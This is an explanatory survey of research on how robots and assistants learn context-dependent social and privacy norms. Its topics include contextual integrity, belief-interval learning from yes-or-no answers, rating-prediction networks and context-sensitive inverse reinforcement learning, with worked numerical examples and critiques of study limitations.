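When a patient tells a doctor about an illness, the patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information is medical, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the sender and recipient change and the doctor breaks the patient's confidence, which violates the established norm.

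Nissenbaum then asks whether the norm is justified, considering whose interests it serves, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of healthcare. The employer has an interest in hiring healthy people. But patients who fear that the wrong people will learn of an illness may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. If the illness is contagious, the same reasoning may justify telling public health officials against the patient's wishes.

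The five parameters explain why the message robot can make the same sounds in the same room and be right one day and wrong the next. If guests have arrived, for example, the recipients have changed. Urgency can also be part of the norm. Nissenbaum sets no limit on possible transmission principles, so one could be "only if delay would endanger the subject". Under that principle, the norm permits a robot to tell a paramedic about its owner's allergy, so the robot isn't sacrificing privacy for safety. I think this describes many emergencies better than a trade-off does, although someone still has to decide how much danger is enough.

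The theory fits the bathroom scene less well because it concerns information, and a person in the bath may object to a robot bursting in even if it records nothing. The dinner scene raises a different problem, because the robot inferred the allergy from a conversation instead of being told about it. Nissenbaum identifies such inference as a central difficulty with modern data analysis, since the norms for the original information may not be adequate for what someone can infer from it.

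Nissenbaum also favours established norms by default, arguing that they usually represent a settled compromise between interests. Critics can reply that many norms became established because they suited the powerful, and Nissenbaum hopes that the evaluation would expose such cases. A robot that only learned a household's norms would have no such evaluation.

### Inferring what people may share

Early computer models of contextual integrity needed someone to write the norms down. In *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Criado and Such (2015) designed a program that infers them from the messages its user receives. For each contact and topic, it estimates how likely the contact is to approve of discussing that topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.5 when there is no evidence. In the experiments, it rose by 0.1 whenever the contact mentioned the topic and fell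 by 0.01 at each time step. The decrease is much smaller because people can approve of a topic without mentioning it.

When the user writes a message, the program determines which group the message belongs to, such as colleagues or friends, and combines the members' scores with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest scores. Suppose one colleague often sends crude jokes and has a score of 0.9 for that topic, while two others each have 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.37, but the harmonic mean is 0.14, so one colleague's habits don't lead the program to treat the jokes as acceptable for the whole office.

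The program warns the user if a message is less appropriate than those the user usually exchanges with that recipient. Two friends who regularly swap crude jokes therefore see no warning. The user always makes the final decision.

The program's second check is whether information might spread to other people. In one example, Alice wants to tell her family that Mary is pregnant. Alice's brother-in-law works at the same company as Mary, where nobody has mentioned the pregnancy. The program warns Alice that the news could reach the office through him.

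Rare topics are a problem for a learner that relies on frequency. If someone announces a wedding to colleagues who have only ever discussed work, the program issues a warning, just as it would for an obscene joke. It learns the difference only if the user sends the message anyway. Colleagues reply to the wedding announcement, which raises the topic's score, but they ignore the joke. This weakness would be more serious with urgent messages. People rarely mention gas leaks at home, but a robot shouldn't infer from this that the subject is improper.

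Criado and Such tested the program only on simulated users. When everyone else in the network knew and followed the norms, users who obeyed the program sent 90 per cent fewer inappropriate messages than users who picked topics at random. In a harder test, where half the users ignored the norms and 40 per cent followed them, the reduction was 35 per cent. Real people don't choose topics at random, so the benefit to them would probably be smaller. When few users followed the norms, the program classified almost every topic as inappropriate, and its users sent fewer messages.

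Criado and Such say explicitly that these norms describe what is common rather than what is moral. In terms of Malle and colleagues' definition, the program estimates prevalence but has only indirect evidence of demand, such as whether people reply.

### A robot that keeps confidences

*CONFIDANT* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) used people's judgements instead of message counts. The software, also called CONFIDANT, helps a robot decide whether to repeat a conversation it has overheard. In one scene, the robot hears a teenager, Barbara, planning to sneak out to a party. Later, her father asks the robot where she is.

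Tang and colleagues' study design draws on communication privacy management theory rather than contextual integrity. The theory holds that people treat private information as something they own, and that those they share it with become co-owners who are expected to respect agreed boundaries. The researchers wrote 16 scenes involving possible breaches of privacy and took another 42 from film scripts. They asked 174 people, who each saw five scenes, to judge how private each conversation was and whether sharing it was appropriate. They then used the average answers to sort the conversations into three levels of control: low (15 scenes), moderate (27) and high (16).

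The software describes each conversation by features such as its topic and emotional tone, where it took place, how many people were present, their relationship, and whether anyone said something like "don't tell anyone". It then looks for combinations of features associated with particular levels of control. One rule it learned assigns high control to slightly negative conversations between two people with a professional relationship.

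The rules learned from 46 scenes predicted the right level for 8 of the 12 unseen scenes, or 67 per cent. Always answering "moderate" would be right for 47 per cent of the full set. With only 12 test scenes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rules' accuracy runs from about 39 to 86 per cent, so the test doesn't show that they do better than always answering "moderate".

In a second study, 95 people watched videos of a robot answering questions about earlier conversations. In one version it followed CONFIDANT, and in the other it repeated everything. On a scale from 0 to 6, respect for privacy averaged 3.66 with CONFIDANT and 1.70 without it. Trust averaged 2.87 with CONFIDANT, still below the middle of the scale, and 1.51 without it. People dislike a robot that repeats everything, but Tang and colleagues did not include one that shared nothing, so the study can't show whether the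 learned rules are better than silence.

The features describe the conversation the robot overheard but not the person now asking about it, whom Nissenbaum calls the recipient. There is also no feature for urgency, though Barbara's father might have a much stronger claim to an answer if she had been missing for a day. To protect their participants, Tang and colleagues also left out highly sensitive subjects such as abuse and severe illness, where keeping a confidence can do serious harm.

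### When people accept an interruption

Even a message with nothing private in it can come at a bad moment. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, put a smart speaker in 20 shared dormitory rooms for a week. Several times a day it asked the 40 students the question in the title, and they answered yes or no and said what they were doing. Of 3,500 usable answers, 53 per cent were yes. The activity made a large difference:

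| Activity | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Just back from outside the building | 98% |
| Using the internet or a phone | 92% |
| Resting | 85% |
| Doing chores | 85% |
| Watching videos | 72% |
| Eating | 60% |
| Talking face to face | 40% |
| Playing a video game | 36% |
| Working or studying | 21% |
| Preparing to sleep | 11% |

Concentration explains much of the pattern, but students also refused when they were in a hurry, tired or unable to hear or speak easily. Movement also helped predict their answers. Students said yes to the speaker 96 per cent of the time when they were coming in and 82 per cent when they were switching activities, but only 35 per cent when they were leaving.

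Having a roommate present made little difference overall: 50 per cent said yes, compared with 55 per cent when alone. But in interviews, some students said they had refused because they didn't want to disturb a roommate. There was also nothing private for the speaker to reveal, so the small difference doesn't show that other people's presence is unimportant when a message is confidential.

For studying, timing mattered as much as the activity. Students said yes to 18 per cent of randomly timed questions, but to 73 per cent of those that came as they moved between activities (30 of 41 cases). The message robot could use such figures to decide whether to wait for a break. Suppose its owner is studying and speaking at a bad moment lowers the robot's rating by 2 points. The expected loss is 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 points if it speaks now and 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 points if it waits for the next break, a difference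 of 1.1 points. If the break is 20 minutes away, the robot should speak now only if each minute of delay would lower the rating by more than 0.055 points. A pan burning on the stove would easily justify interrupting, but a reminder to buy toilet paper would not.

The students' answers cover only the downside of interrupting. Cha and colleagues told them to imagine services such as grocery reminders and film bookings, and the paper discusses how hurried the student was rather than how urgent the message was. A student who said no to being interrupted might therefore still have welcomed a fire warning.

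Research on assistants that speak without being asked suggests that content often matters more than timing. Bérubé, Nißen and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive behavior in voice assistants*, reviewed 21 studies and found clear benefits only in emergencies and safety-critical situations, with mixed results for other uses. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier work on phone notifications, in which people's willingness to be interrupted depended on what they were doing, the message's content and source, and how they had responded before.

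How the assistant speaks also matters, and the most effective tone isn't always the most pleasant. *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (2024) cites a finding that drivers liked notifications in an assertive voice less but were more likely to respond to them. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a road warning, but not for a message that can wait.

Only two of the 21 studies that Bérubé and colleagues reviewed used an assistant that took account of who was present. So the literature on assistants that speak unasked contains little evidence about the message robot's hardest case, an urgent message that some people in the room shouldn't hear. The review does distinguish assistants that deliver a message at once from those that first ask permission, for example by saying "I have something to tell you". Asking first reveals almost nothing and lets the owner leave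 the room before hearing the rest. But it delays the message slightly, and the owner may not answer.

People also seem to favour a robot that asks when its urgent task conflicts with someone else's needs. The Open Roboethics initiative, which involves the public in decisions about robot design, surveyed eight people about a robot that needs an elevator to deliver mail. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), by a researcher on the project, describes 12 versions of the scene. They differed in whether the mail was urgent, whether the other person was inside the elevator or waiting for it, and whether that person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair. The robot could give way, do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry.

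When the mail was not urgent, respondents wanted the robot to give way, whoever the other person was, and thought refusing to yield was the worst choice. When it was urgent, they preferred the robot to explain and ask rather than just take the elevator, and thought doing nothing was the worst choice. The researchers used these rankings as rewards to train a real robot, which learned to pick the favoured action for each version.

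Eight respondents are too few to show that a wheelchair makes no difference. Regardless of the survey, explaining and asking is useful because the robot has information about how urgent its own errand is but can only guess at the urgency of the other person's, and asking is an easy way to find out.

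## Learning from ratings and yes-or-no answers

A robot that asks people what is appropriate has to combine their answers, even when they conflict. It also has to track how many answers it has, because three yeses out of three give the same average as 300 out of 300 but are much weaker evidence. Sarathy and colleagues designed an early algorithm for this in 2017. For each norm in each context, it stores a belief interval, a lower and an upper bound on how strongly the evidence supports the norm. More recent systems mostly use neural networks to predict ratings. They also have to handle scarce and conflicting answers, but both problems are easier to see in the older algorithm's arithmetic.

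### Belief and plausibility

The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a framework for combining uncertain evidence. With ordinary probabilities, a learner must divide all its confidence between "permitted" and "not permitted", even before it has any evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory lets it leave some of that confidence, which the theory calls mass, uncommitted. Two numbers then describe the evidence:

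- belief is the mass that supports the norm
- plausibility is 1 minus the mass that counts against it

Suppose the message robot puts a mass of 0.6 on "the household permits announcing this kind of message", 0.1 on "the household doesn't permit it", and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Belief is 0.6 and plausibility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the interval is [0.6, 0.9]. Its width, 0.3, is the uncommitted mass. A robot with no evidence has the interval [0, 1].

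### From answers to intervals

The algorithm takes one record per source. A source can be a person who answers questions, a person whose conduct the robot observes, or a sign on the wall. Each record contains a context, a list of norms for that context, the source's endorsement of each norm (1 for yes, 0 for no, or a marker for unknown), and a weight for the source's reliability. For example, the owner's sister might say that when a message is private and urgent, the robot may pass it on quietly (1) but may not announce it (0), and that she isn't sure whether the robot may wait (unknown).

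A list of k norms has 2^k possible patterns of yes and no, so the 14 actions in the human experiment behind the algorithm give 16,384 patterns. Working with whole patterns lets a learner represent connections between norms, such as the fact that places that forbid talking usually forbid yelling too. If all the answers are clear, though, it can update each norm separately:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the answer

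new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the answer

Here p₁ is the weight on old evidence, p₂ is the weight on the new answer, and they add up to 1. After a clear yes, the belief and plausibility given the answer are both 1. After a clear no, they are both 0. Sarathy and colleagues don't give values for the weights, so the following example uses 0.9 and 0.1:

| Answer | Belief | Plausibility | Width |
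|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| No | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Yes | 0.181 | 0.91 | 0.729 |

Every clear answer, yes or no, multiplies the width by 0.9. After n answers the width is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 after 10 and 0.12 after 20. A designer can give an unreliable source less influence by lowering p₂. With p₂ at 0.02, for instance, a first yes from a guest would only move the interval to [0.02, 1].

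It would be better to skip "unknown" answers. An unknown has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so putting it through the formula would widen an interval of 0.12 to 0.21, even though the robot has lost no information.

### What the interval leaves out

With clear answers, the interval depends on only two quantities, its width w and the share of yes answers s, where later answers count for more:

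belief = (1 − w) × s

plausibility = (1 − w) × s + w

If a household is evenly divided, the interval therefore closes in on 0.5. Twenty answers that alternate between yes and no, starting with yes, give [0.42, 0.54]. This has nearly the same midpoint as [0, 1], for which the robot should ask someone. But here it already has plenty of answers, and more of the same won't help, so it should find out who disagrees, or whether people are imagining different situations. For example, those who say yes may be picturing a house without guests.

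Fixed weights also make the order of the answers matter. Ten yeses followed by ten noes give [0.23, 0.35], while ten noes followed by ten yeses give [0.65, 0.77]. The intervals don't overlap, although the totals are the same, because the last ten answers have almost three times the weight of the first ten. Giving later answers more weight is useful if norms are changing, but it is a mistake if the robot happened to ask all the adults before all the children.

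One remedy is to reduce the weight on each new answer, to 1/2 for the first, 1/3 for the second, and so on. After n answers, y of them yes, the interval is [y/(n + 1), (y + 1)/(n + 1)], regardless of their order. The algorithm allows this because it sets the weights anew for each answer, but the robot would be slow to notice a change in the norms. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, instead ran through the same answers repeatedly in random orders. This reduces the influence of any one order, but with fixed weights each pass also narrows the interval, even though there are no new answers.

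### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's answers about whether various actions are permitted in a library and in a boardroom. The answers covered reading, talking, walking and listening for both contexts, using computers for the library only, and drinking for the boardroom only.

Two simulated agents moved from the library into the boardroom, processing answers as they went. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway, so it counted the answers it received there towards both rooms. These are some of the results:

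| Norm | Share who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 1.00 | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | no answers | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

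For all ten norms with answers, Agent 1's interval contained the share of people who said yes. The interval's width depends on the number of answers. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that the remaining width reflects imperfect agreement among those people, but the intervals for reading and talking in the library are both 0.37 wide, even though everyone agreed that reading is allowed and people were split over talking. Dividing the lower bound by one minus the width gives approximately the share who said yes. For talking in the library, the result is 0.27 / (1 − 0.37) = 0.43, very close to the true 0.42. The midpoint is a poor estimate of this share. For reading, it is only about 0.82, although everyone said yes.

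Agent 2's intervals for the four shared actions were narrower, about 0.22 wide, because it had counted some answers twice. But six of its ten intervals did not contain the true share. For example, it concluded that talking in the library was much more acceptable than people had said. It also became somewhat confident about using computers in the boardroom, based only on answers about the library. A robot that misidentifies its context can therefore become more confident while becoming less accurate.

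The test shows that the algorithm can keep two contexts apart when the agent recognises them. It doesn't measure whether the algorithm can predict anyone's judgement, because the shares in the table come from the same answers the agents processed.

### Pepper asks what is allowed

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, adapted this way of representing norms for a real Pepper robot. They manually drove it to ten places on the Penn State campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place, Pepper filmed its surroundings and either guessed the type of place or classed it as new. It was right at four of the five places of a new type and four of the five of a type it had already seen. The experimenter then typed in the correct label, so the mistakes didn't affect what Pepper learned about norms.

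Next, Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its actions were permitted there. It picked the actions to ask about at random from a list of six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching through its camera and walking. The experimenter typed the answers, relying on results from earlier studies rather than asking the people who used these places. The study therefore shows that a robot can recognise a place, ask about it and store the answers, but gives little evidence about what people on the campus wanted. Ayub and Wagner also did not have Pepper use the norms to choose its actions, which they left for future work.

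The width of Pepper's intervals indicates disagreement between answers, whereas in the original algorithm it indicates missing evidence. A single answer set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], which represents complete certainty. When the experimenter said no to talking quietly in the first library and yes in the second, the interval widened to [0, 0.5].

The published results suggest that each apparently certain interval rests on a single answer. Six actions in five types of place make 30 cells, and Pepper filled 24 of them, six with intervals that show conflicting answers. It could ask three questions at each of ten places, or 30 in all. If it asked all 30, the six cells with conflicts received two answers each and the other 18 received one each. In that case, Pepper got contradictory answers every time it asked about the same action twice in the same type of place.

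### Contexts nobody has rated

Pepper had to learn about only five types of place. A grid covering every combination of ten yes-or-no context features and three actions would have 3,072 cells. At about 40 ratings per cell, the number Strimling and colleagues report for the US survey, filling the grid would take about 123,000 ratings.

Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, ran into this problem on a small scale. They used the belief-interval algorithm to learn how to interpret polite requests. "Can you get some noodles?" usually means "get me some noodles", but this may depend on whether the listener is a waiter and whether the conversation takes place in a restaurant or at a friend's house. Each of 37 people on a college campus judged two of the four combinations of listener and place. That gave 74 answers per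 norm if the researchers ignored context, about 37 if they distinguished one feature, and 18.5 on average if they distinguished both. The belief interval was typically 0.08 wide with 74 answers and 0.27 wide with 37. Halving the number of answers takes the square root of the width, so 18.5 answers would give a width of about 0.52.

Wen and colleagues then kept only the norms whose intervals had midpoints above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.81, six norms remained, and none of them depended on both features. Norms that depended on both had intervals 0.52 wide, so even a unanimous yes would put their midpoints at only 0.74. The threshold removes the most specific norms because they have few answers, even when everyone agrees about them. A robot that selected its norms this way would keep the general rules but lose many of the exceptions.

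A learner can avoid starting from nothing in every cell by adding up separate effects, as in the formula for the US grid, but with privacy and urgency in place of behaviour and situation. Suppose the household has rated every kind of message except private, urgent ones. The robot can then predict the missing ratings:

private and urgent = private only + urgent only − neither

| Action | Prediction | Household's actual rating | Difference |
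|---|---|---|---|
| Announce aloud | −2 + 3 − 0 = 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Tell the owner quietly | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Wait | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 | −2 | +1 |

The robot's method assumes that urgency improves announcing by 3 points whether or not the message is private. When the message is private, however, urgency improves announcing by only 1 point in this household, and it improves telling the owner quietly by 3 points instead of 0. The robot therefore announces a private message to the whole room, which earns −1, when telling the owner quietly would have earned 3.

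The numbers in the last column are interaction terms. An interaction term is what a combination of features adds beyond their separate effects. With one included, the model for announcing becomes:

rating = 0 − 2 × private + 3 × urgent − 2 × private × urgent

Here "private" and "urgent" are each 1 if the description fits the message and 0 if it doesn't. The last term matters only when both are 1.

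The robot can't detect the mistake by checking how well the additive formula fits the ratings it already has. The formula has three adjustable numbers per action (a starting level and two effects), so it fits any three ratings perfectly. Only a rating from the fourth context can reveal the interaction.

A model that included every possible interaction would again need one number per cell. A common compromise is to include only interactions between pairs of features. With ten yes-or-no features, the additive model has 11 numbers per action, the model with pairs has 56, and the full grid has 1,024. The compromise fails if a norm depends on three features together. For example, a household might allow the robot to announce a private, urgent message as long as only family members are in the room.

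### Choosing the next question

If the robot can ask only a few questions, choosing them at random, as Pepper did, is wasteful. Asking about the norm with the widest interval is better but can still lead to questions about situations that hardly ever arise, or actions the robot would never choose. A question is most useful if its answer could change what the robot does in a situation it often meets. Its value is roughly:

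how often the context occurs × chance that the answer changes the choice × points gained by the change

In the private, urgent context, the robot predicts 1 for announcing, 0 for telling the owner quietly and −3 for waiting. If it asks about announcing and the answer is −1, telling the owner quietly becomes its best option, and it gains 4 points each time such a message arrives. If one message in 20 is private and urgent, this answer adds an average of 0.2 points per message. Asking about waiting would be much less useful, because the prediction would have to be more than 4 points too low for the answer to change the robot's choice.

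The robot doesn't know in advance that the answer will be −1, so it has to estimate the chance of a surprising answer. It makes sense to ask about combinations of features that each matter a lot separately, because those features are more likely to interact strongly. Ayub and Wagner limited the questions to three per place because they expected that asking more would annoy people.

### Networks that predict ratings

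Neural networks can learn how inputs interact without a designer listing the interactions, because their layers combine the inputs in many ways. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, generated 1,000 scenes of a robot in a simulated living room and had 15 people per scene rate how appropriate 16 actions were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scenes varied in details such as the number of people, the distance to the nearest child and whether music was playing. When the robot was close to someone, people found vacuuming less appropriate but starting a conversation more appropriate.

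Their network received 29 numbers describing each scene and predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.48 points. For each prediction, it also estimated two kinds of uncertainty, one from the scatter in the ratings and one about the network's own weights. In principle, a robot could use these two estimates to distinguish disagreement among people from a lack of data, which it could not do with a single interval width. The simulator supplied the 29 numbers exactly, but a real robot would have to estimate them from its sensors.

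In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) trained a network directly on images, one kind of room at a time, starting with a home and continuing through five office spaces. The images were again synthetic. For each scene, the system makes one picture of the room with the people covered up and another of the people without the room. Separate parts of the network process the two pictures, and later layers combine the results, so the effect of a group of people on the network's output can depend on the room they are in.

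Networks that learn in stages tend to overwrite what they learned earlier. To prevent this, Karpinski and colleagues kept 60 scenes from earlier rooms and mixed them into later training. With these scenes, the error on earlier rooms grew by 0.02 points as the network learned new rooms, compared with 0.08 points without the scenes.

The finished network's predictions had a typical error of 0.78 points on the five-point scale and a correlation of 0.55 with the average human ratings. Separating the room from the people made little difference. A network that saw the whole image had an error of 0.79 and a correlation of 0.53, and when the networks trained on all the rooms at once, the whole-image version was slightly better. The results show that a network can learn new rooms without forgetting old ones. They do not show that it can judge a room for which it has no ratings, because the test scenes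 came from the same six rooms as the training scenes.

### When averages hide a minority

All these methods except the belief interval learn from or aim at average ratings, and the belief interval records only the share of people who answered yes. One objection is that both summaries can hide minority views. Suppose four members of a household rate having deliveries announced at 2, and the fifth, who gets migraines, rates it at −3. The average is 1, so the robot announces every delivery.

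One reply is to predict each person's ratings separately. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, do this with a method from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films to people based on the ratings of others with similar tastes. Each person, scene and action gets a short list of numbers, and training adjusts these until they reproduce the known ratings. In simplified form, the prediction is:

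rating = sum of (person × scene × action) + person's usual level + scene's usual level + overall level

The sum runs over the positions in the three lists. For example, one position might come to represent worries about robots near children. Its value would then be high for people who have that worry and for scenes with children in them. The full system also uses a description of the scene, which helps when a scene has few ratings.

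Ozbey and colleagues tested this on an extended version of the living-room data, with 9,238 sets of ratings from 444 people who each rated about 21 scenes. Their best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with individual ratings when it was given only the scene, and 0.57 when it was also given the rater's identity. The typical error fell from 1.26 to 1.09 points. The method improved fastest with the first ratings it received, which is encouraging for a robot that can't ask many questions.

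Part of the gain may come from people using the scale differently, since someone who gives high ratings to everything doesn't necessarily hold different norms. The results don't separate this from disagreement about particular scenes. Ozbey and colleagues also split the ratings at random, so the model had usually been trained on other ratings from the same person. A robot would still have to ask a new guest several questions before it could predict their ratings better than the average rating does.

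Given these figures, much of the network's apparent error of 0.78 in *Mind the Context* could be noise in the ratings it was compared with. That study averaged only about three ratings per image. If individual ratings usually lie a little over a point from the true average, an average of three is typically off by about 0.7 points.

A robot that predicts each person's ratings separately still needs a rule for combining them when all five members of the household are in the kitchen. If each of them rates waiting at 0, a robot that maximises the average rating will announce the parcel, while one that maximises the lowest rating will wait. The second rule protects the person with migraines, but it also lets anyone who dislikes announcements veto them. To choose well, the robot needs to know why someone objects. In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) found that adding people's explanations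 to a language model's initial guesses improved predictions of which robot actions are appropriate.

Strong disagreement, for example over whether a robot should serve drinks at a party, may also mean that people have preferences but no shared norm. In that case, the robot can serve each person as they like. The robot can't tell a preference from a norm using ratings of the action alone, so it would also have to ask whether people would object to someone else being served differently.

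### Ratings of people and ratings of robots

A second objection is that the answers in the library and boardroom test concerned what people may do, and a robot may have to follow different norms. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) discusses a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues that provides some evidence for this. Across two online experiments, 316 participants judged a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save four. They had a stronger expectation that the robot would make the sacrifice, and they blamed it more than the human for doing nothing. They blamed humans more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, although they generally considered the sacrifice permissible. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports further evidence of this difference from three later studies.

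When people judge a robot's rescue decisions, they consider more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescue dilemmas in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.

Life-and-death dilemmas are also very different from the situations that most household norms cover. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes experiments by de Graaf and Malle on more ordinary behaviour, such as a nurse bringing a big present to an ill boy. People judged some behaviours similarly whether a human or a robot performed them, and others differently. So ratings of human behaviour are useful evidence for a robot, but a designer can't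 assume that any particular rating applies when a robot does the same thing.

The most direct solution is to ask people about robots, as in the living-room studies. If that is too expensive, a designer can have people rate a small sample of cells for both a human and a robot, and use the differences to correct the rest. If announcements by a robot score 0.5 points lower on average in the sample, the designer subtracts 0.5 from the ratings of a human's announcements in the remaining cells. This correction also assumes that effects add, and it can fail in the same way. People might mind a robot's announcements more than a person's when the message is trivial, but object more to a robot's silence when the message is urgent. The sample should therefore include private and urgent messages as well as ordinary ones.

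## Learning from demonstrations when the reward depends on context

Ratings take up people's time, so a robot that learned mostly by watching would be easier to live with. But basic inverse reinforcement learning fits a single reward function to all contexts. Suppose the message robot sees a family member call out one urgent message and whisper another, which is about somebody's test results. If the robot's description of the situation leaves out privacy, its best explanation is that the family doesn't care whether it calls out or whispers urgent messages.

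### The price of a larger state

The obvious remedy is to add privacy, urgency and every other context feature to the state. This works in principle, but the computation grows quickly with the number of features. A standard planner goes through every combination of state, action and possible next state, and repeats this round until the values of the actions settle. With |S| states and |A| actions, one round takes about |S|² × |A| steps. Five yes-or-no context features multiply the number of states by 2⁵ = 32 and the work per round by 32² = 1,024. Ten features multiply the work by about a million. Inverse reinforcement learning takes even more computation, because the learner usually has to plan again each time it adjusts the reward function.

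The computation required grows more slowly if the context can't change during a task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky et al., 2019) studied fixed contexts, such as a patient's age during treatment. Even then, the run-time of standard methods grew with the number of contexts.

If the learner treats each context as a separate set of states, it also needs demonstrations in each one. Families can rarely provide these for contexts such as a fire while guests are in the house.

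### Planning with only the active norms

Most norms don't apply most of the time. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, used this fact to break one large planning problem into many small ones. Their modular normative Markov decision process starts with a model of the task alone and adds norms, each with conditions that switch it on and off, a penalty for breaking it and a priority. The agent plans in advance for every set of norms that can be active together, using the task's reward minus the penalties. While it acts, it checks which norms are active and looks up the plan for that set. If two active norms contradict each other, it obeys the one with the higher priority.

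In one of their traffic simulations, a hospital emergency activates a high-priority norm that lets the car drive fast and ignore stop signs. The car then follows a plan that accounts for the emergency, without having to consider emergencies on ordinary trips.

In random test problems, the computing time for a model with all the norms grew exponentially with the number of norms. Beyond 20 norms, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues could not compute this model on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The modular version grew much more slowly as long as only a few norms could be active at once. If every norm can interact with every other, the modular version is as large as the full one.

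However, a designer still has to write down all the penalties and the conditions that activate each norm. For a household, that means knowing in advance how bad it is to interrupt dinner and exactly when a message counts as urgent.

### One reward function per norm

*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces those hand-written parts with parts learned from demonstrations. The paper defines context as whatever affects the norms but is independent of the task and outside the agent's control. In its example, a privacy norm applies when a home robot enters a bathroom where someone may be present, but not when it enters the kitchen.

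Each norm k has its own reward function, which depends only on the state:

R_k(s) = θ_k · f(s)

Here f(s) is a list of features of the state s, such as whether the robot is next to a guest, and θ_k is a list of numbers measuring how good or bad each feature is under that norm. The task has a reward function too. Because rewards depend on the state, the message robot's state would have to record who heard the message, not just that the owner is informed.

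A small neural network, the activation function, then determines how much each norm counts. It takes the state s and the context c and gives a weight w_k(s, c) to each norm and to the task. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Unlike in the earlier modular system, where a norm was either on or off, a norm here can be partly active, and the learner works out for itself when each norm applies.

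To predict what a person will do, the method combines the norms and applies the noisy-choice rule:

combined value of a = sum over k of w_k(s, c) × Q_k(s, a)

P(a | s, c) ∝ exp(β × combined value of a)

Q_k(s, a) is the value of action a for an agent that optimizes only for norm k. Once the robot has learned the rewards and weights, it uses the same two lines to choose its actions.

### Weighing the norms or obeying the strongest

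Guo and colleagues allow two ways of combining norms. The agent can weigh them all, as in the formula above, or follow only the norm with the highest activation score. These can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose the message robot has learned a privacy norm and an urgency norm with these values:

| | Announce aloud | Tell the owner quietly | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy norm alone | −3 | 1 | 2 |
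| Urgency norm alone | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Both, with equal weights | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With equal weights the robot tells the owner quietly. If it obeys only the more active norm, it waits when privacy is ahead and announces when urgency is ahead. It never picks the compromise, because telling the owner quietly is only the second-best action under either norm. (With noisy choice and β = 1, it would still tell the owner quietly about 27 per cent of the time by chance, compared with 74 per cent when it weighs both norms.)

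Weighing the norms also tolerates larger errors in the activation scores. Telling the owner quietly remains the best action for any privacy weight between 0.2 and 0.83. A robot that obeys the strongest norm switches from announcing to waiting when the privacy weight crosses 0.5, so a small error in judging how private a message is could make it announce a secret to the room or hold back a warning.

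Obeying one norm at a time makes more sense when a compromise between the alternatives is useless. A waiter with two thirsty guests at opposite ends of a room should go to one of them first, because standing halfway between them helps neither.

### Fitting the rewards and weights together

The learner doesn't know the reward functions or the activation function at the start. It looks for the versions that make the demonstrations most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Each demonstration is a sequence of states, contexts and actions. Apart from the chance of the starting state, the likelihood of all of them together is:

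L = product over all steps of p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) × p(c_t) × P(a_t | s_t, c_t)

The factors are the chance of reaching the state, the chance of the context and the chance that the person picks the action. Only the last depends on what the learner is estimating, so the learner can ignore the other two. It adds up the logarithms of P(a_t | s_t, c_t) and adjusts its parameters in small steps to increase the total.

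Two gradients tell it which way to adjust them. For the reward parameters θ_k of norm k:

∇ log P(a | s, c) = β × w_k(s, c) × [∇Q_k(s, a) − average of ∇Q_k over all actions]

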